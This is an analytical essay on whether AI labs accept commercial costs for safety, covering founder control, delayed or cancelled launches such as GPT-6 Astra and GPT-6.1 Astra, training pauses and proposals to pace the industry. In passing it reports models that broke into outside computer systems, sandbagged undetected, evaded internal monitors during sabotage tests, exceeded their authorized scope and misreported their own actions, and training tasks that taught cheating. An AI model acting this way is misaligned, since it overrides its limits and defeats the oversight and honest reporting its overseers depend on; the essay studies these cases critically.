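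Founder control can protect a plan for growth as well as a plan for safety. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged Zuckerberg to cut Meta's staff and sharply limit its spending on virtual worlds. He cut 11,000 jobs the next month but kept spending heavily on virtual worlds. In the disputes over Meta's companion chatbots and Grok's image editing, the reported pressure for fewer restrictions also came from Zuckerberg and Musk themselves. These cases show that founder control protects safety only if the founder makes safety a priority. They don't show that ordinary voting rights would have made the products safer, because shareholders might also have wanted fewer restrictions.

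Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can probably demand shares with extra votes more easily, so the share structure may not have caused the difference. The figures also measure only returns to investors, and a company can do well for its shareholders while harming other people.

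Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's founders can use their voting control to ignore a shareholder who wants faster growth, but they still need revenue to pay suppliers. Voting control therefore gives founders less freedom as their lab promises to buy more computing power.

One side of this argument is partly concerned with the power to force a launch, and the other with the power to stop one. Suppose a lab considers 100 launches that it ought to cancel, and a founder acting alone would cancel 60. If impatient investors could force through a quarter of those 60, the lab would cancel only 45. If independent directors could instead block half of the 40 that the founder approves, it would cancel 80. A lab can deny investors the power to force launches and still give directors the power to stop them. Meta and xAI have only denied investors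 that power. Anthropic's structure attempts both, but its trust is not known to have stopped anything the founders wanted to do, so nobody can yet say whether the founders and their employees would accept being overruled.

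## Releases and training runs that labs delayed or cancelled

Dario Amodei stopped a launch at Anthropic in 2022, though the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust may never have stopped one. OpenAI has since delayed several models and cancelled one. These decisions are evidence that labs don't always put growth ahead of caution. How much they weaken the case made by the labs' critics depends on what the lab gave up each time and whether it had other reasons to wait.

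### Anthropic's first Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, for TIME, that Amodei knew a launch could make the company rich and famous but chose to keep testing the chatbot internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

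In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei said he had worried that a launch could start an arms race with other companies and leave too little time to build AI systems safely. Once ChatGPT had started the race anyway, he saw no reason to keep waiting. He thinks the world "probably gained a few months" from the delay.

The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they feared other companies would launch chatbots first. If a lab holds a model back without publicly promising to do so, its rivals have little reason to stop worrying that it will launch before them.

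Perrigo writes that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei says the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". They may be right, but the sacrifice looks larger in hindsight than it did at the time. Even OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to be so popular, so Amodei couldn't have known how much he was giving up.

No written rule required Anthropic to wait, since it published its first safety policy a year later. The delay depended on Amodei's judgment, and he had unusual freedom because the company had what Sitkin calls slack. It had few customers to disappoint and had raised plenty of money, including $500 million from the cryptocurrency company FTX. A delay of that length would be much harder now that Anthropic has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion.

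### Two shorter delays in 2025

In February 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team messaged Amodei on Slack. They worried that without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help make biological weapons, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, summarizing an investigation by TIME, reports that the concern came from a controlled trial. Five members of the team spent hours studying the results in a hotel room and still weren't sure the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the launch by 10 days.

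Two months later, OpenAI's testers also had doubts before the release of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o. But they had only an impression that something was off, while Anthropic's team had trial results about a danger named in the company's written policy. The Anthropic team's warning also reached the chief executive directly. Still, the ten-day delay may not have been long enough to settle the question. In May, Anthropic released its next major model with stronger protections against biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

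The model OpenAI delayed that summer was open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. The company had expected to release it early in the summer, but postponed it in June and again in July, days before the new launch date. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman's explanation that OpenAI needed more safety tests and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". By contrast, OpenAI can withdraw a bad ChatGPT update within days, as it did with HH.

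Safety may not have been OpenAI's only reason for the delays. When Altman announced the June delay, he hinted at an "unexpected and quite amazing" development. In July Aidan Clark, who led the project, said OpenAI wanted a model it was "proud of along every axis", which could mean quality as much as safety. Hours before the July announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model that people would have compared with OpenAI's.

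OpenAI released its open-weight models on August 5. It also published research in which its staff had trained one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could achieve. This supports Altman's explanation, because the company did the kind of testing he had said it needed. But OpenAI lost little by waiting. A free model brings in no subscriptions, and the company mostly missed out on some attention from programmers.

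### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is a harder test because OpenAI expected to sell it. By September 2026, the company had annualized revenue of nearly $50 billion and faced strong competition for business customers. It was also under scrutiny because models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. The company said it would expand testing and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It also said it would pause any internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration, which was then working out how to evaluate new models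 before release.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was pausing more of its model work. Altman told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI later said that it had stopped some training for two weeks after the July incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted one large training run on August 28, once new security requirements were in place.

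OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and used them to run commands on the computer. OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and it refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its rules, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with five independent tries would get past those refusals about 36% of the time, so OpenAI also relied on filters and monitoring outside the model.

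OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after first announcing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that a spokesperson attributed the delay to the pause after the Hugging Face breach and to extra safety work. At first, only a small group of trusted testers could use Astra's full hacking abilities. Forlini also reports that OpenAI regarded sales for cyberdefense as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. By limiting access, OpenAI held back a product that customers would have paid for, which is some of the best evidence that a lab has accepted a commercial loss for safety.

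OpenAI was less cautious about Astra being harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, a problem it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026). When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI called the trend serious but launched the model, partly because Astra seemed better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol.

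A drop in flags is less reassuring for a model that is better at avoiding monitors. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but monitors caught half as much of it, there would be half as many flags. But OpenAI also had evidence from tests that tempted the models to break into nearby systems. Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did, though a model might behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested.

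Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. These updates may have made OpenAI less willing to spend another month on monitoring, but no source says they did.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it had dropped the launch because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and at reporting its own actions to users (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training its top models on tasks that involved external tools.

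OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference, where it could have announced the model, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). It acted on test results despite the convenient date, whereas in 2024 it had sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before testing began.

OpenAI also had other new models to sell. GPT-6 Astra had been out for only 25 days, and the company had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. The manager in the aspiration-level example gambles because the safe plan counts as failure, but OpenAI's safe plan in September 2026 was to keep selling the best model it had ever released. Davis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* that the company also planned to use the cancelled model's base for further research. Much of the money spent on training was therefore not wasted.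 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public by November.

The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have hurt sales as well, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. HH's flattery, by contrast, was a fault that many users liked and came back for. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will stop a launch when safety and product quality both favor stopping, but weaker evidence about what it would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

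### Anthropic's slowdown

On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its further pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But according to the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that people had used models without the required protections against biological risks. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but it acknowledged that there could be similar gaps elsewhere.

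Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reported that the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during outside tests. For several weeks, Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of the unreleased models' reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

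The pause was probably already under way when Anthropic said it didn't need one. The two statements can both be true, because stopping some risky training tasks is a much smaller step than stopping work on a model. But someone who read only the August 14 statement would have thought the two companies were further apart than they were.

In April, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month. It had been creating tasks faster than its systems could check them, and flawed tasks can teach a model to cheat. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. This is a rare case of a lab stating that it had moved too fast for a safety check to keep up, though Anthropic did not connect its pace to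 a growth target.

That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Even at $1 million a year each, the engineers' salaries for three months would have totaled less than $40 million, or about 11 hours of revenue at the $30 billion a year Anthropic was then earning. Delaying new features probably cost much more. But Anthropic, like OpenAI in September, was growing fast enough to slow down without missing its own targets.

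By autumn, Anthropic had also taken the other steps that Zarkesh credits it with, including delaying its next large training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced in recent months that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

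### Altman and the stock listing

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Fortune published an interview in which Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He said recent safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, also reports Altman's view that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its business.

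Altman gave safety as the reason, but OpenAI had been leaning toward a delay before the July incident. The New York Times had reported in June that the company was likely to wait until 2027, largely because SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after their market debut. Markets were still unsettled in September. Safety concerns may have strengthened a decision that OpenAI had nearly made for financial reasons.

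Staying private could still protect safety. The studies of workplace injuries suggest that firms straining to meet analysts' forecasts may neglect precautions, and a private company has no such forecasts to meet every quarter. But OpenAI still has investors. Altman postponed the listing without giving up the growth target, and a month later the company gave investors its $70 billion revenue forecast.

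In *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) thought Altman's announcement of the delay put pressure on Amodei, who was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic prepared its own listing. Anthropic filed to go public about six weeks later.

### What made caution possible

| Case | Delay | What helped caution | Likely cost to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
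| First Claude, 2022 | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | Amodei's judgment, ample money and few commitments | Possibly billions, seen in hindsight |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 10 days | A written policy, trial results and a direct warning to Amodei | Small |
| OpenAI's open-weight models, 2025 | A few weeks after the July announcement | A release that nobody could reverse | Small |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Several weeks | A written threshold, the July incident and government attention | Delayed sales and limits on a priority product |
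| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Cancelled | Clear test results, the July incident and a new model already on sale | Some lost sales in October |
| Anthropic's training, 2026 | About a month in April, several weeks in summer | Internal monitoring in April, incidents in summer | Delayed features |

Written thresholds helped, most clearly with Astra, where OpenAI had named the danger and promised a response before it knew which product the rule would delay. But Amodei held back the first Claude without a written rule, and Anthropic slowed down in 2026 after dropping its commitment to pause. A threshold also covers only the dangers written into it, which may be why the decline in monitorability did not stop Astra's launch.

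The incidents of July 2026 may have mattered more. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face breach had started a broader change in thinking at the labs (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). Caution that depends on a recent accident may fade as memories of the accident do, and it comes too late for anyone the accident harmed. Anthropic's April freeze is encouraging because the company acted on warnings from its own monitoring.

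In every case, the company's leaders seem to have accepted the delay. No board, trust or regulator is known to have forced a delay on an unwilling chief executive. These cases show that executives sometimes choose caution, but they don't show that anyone else can require it of them.

The labs may also have had motives other than safety, such as protecting their reputations and keeping their staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. These motives don't make the pauses less useful, but they suggest that labs will favor precautions the public or their own staff can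 easily see, such as a public pause, over less visible ones, such as an extra week of testing.

Legal exposure is harder to assess. Releasing a Critical model without safeguards would have broken OpenAI's own framework. California's maximum fine would be trivial for a company of its size, but lawsuits from cyberattack victims might not be. No public document shows that lawyers influenced any of these decisions. Technical unreadiness is a stronger alternative explanation for the open-weight delay and perhaps for GPT-6.1 Astra. It explains little about Astra's August delay, because OpenAI slowed that model for being too capable.

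No lab has published what its caution cost, but rough estimates are possible. If a new model raised OpenAI's sales by 10%, a four-week delay would have cost it about $400 million in September 2026, or 0.3% of the $130 billion in cash it later reported. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost more. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $12 billion below its internal outlook. If the cancellation caused the whole gap, it was costing OpenAI about $1 billion a month by then, but it almost certainly caused much less, since the Journal's sources blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. After cancelling the model, OpenAI also told investors to expect $70 billion, so its managers apparently did not expect a large loss.

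Like the scandals, these cases are not a random sample. Companies like to announce launches they stopped for safety, and may describe an ordinary delay as a safety decision. Labs may also have postponed other models to fix safety problems without telling anyone.

### Proposals to slow the whole industry

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan the summer's pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. By then many executives agreed, at least in public. Amodei and other leaders had signed the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July, and Altman and Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September essay.

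In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier labs, put independent evaluators inside them, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If careful work is not enough to make the next model safe, waiting two or three months won't help much.

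On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI also said that pausing its own training and testing had put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Shared rules would reduce that disadvantage because rivals would have to stop at the same point.

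Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to compute, but later training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone would miss these gains, so OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests.

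Critics suspect these plans would protect the companies proposing them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had rejected a similar charge in 2024, when he told TIME it was "just not true" that most of what Anthropic advocated would help large companies.

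A speed limit on AI development protects the leading lab, while a ceiling on capability helps its rivals. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability, its rival scores 80, and both gain 20 points a year, so the rival is one year behind. If a speed limit halves everyone's progress, the rival is two years behind. If all labs must instead stop at 110 until they have better safeguards, the leader gets there in six months and the rival catches up a year later. Amodei's waiting period is closer to a speed limit, and OpenAI's proposal is closer to a ceiling. If Anthropic is ahead, as Karpf believes, each company's plan suits its position, though that doesn't prove either company chose its plan for this reason.

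A rule that protects the leader could also make AI safer. In the race model, labs cut precautions when their lead is small, so a leader with more time to spare can take more of them. Separately, if complying with the rule cost $50 million a year in audits and evaluators, OpenAI would spend about 0.1% of its revenue, while a small startup might have to close. Amodei's plan partly avoids this problem because it applies only to frontier labs, but it could still discourage a smaller company from becoming one.

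Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this concern, since it would give the government power over training. The OpenAI proposal relies more on agreement among the labs and leaves the exact threshold open, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes. Until the labs or a government set that threshold, a company can endorse the idea without changing its next launch date.
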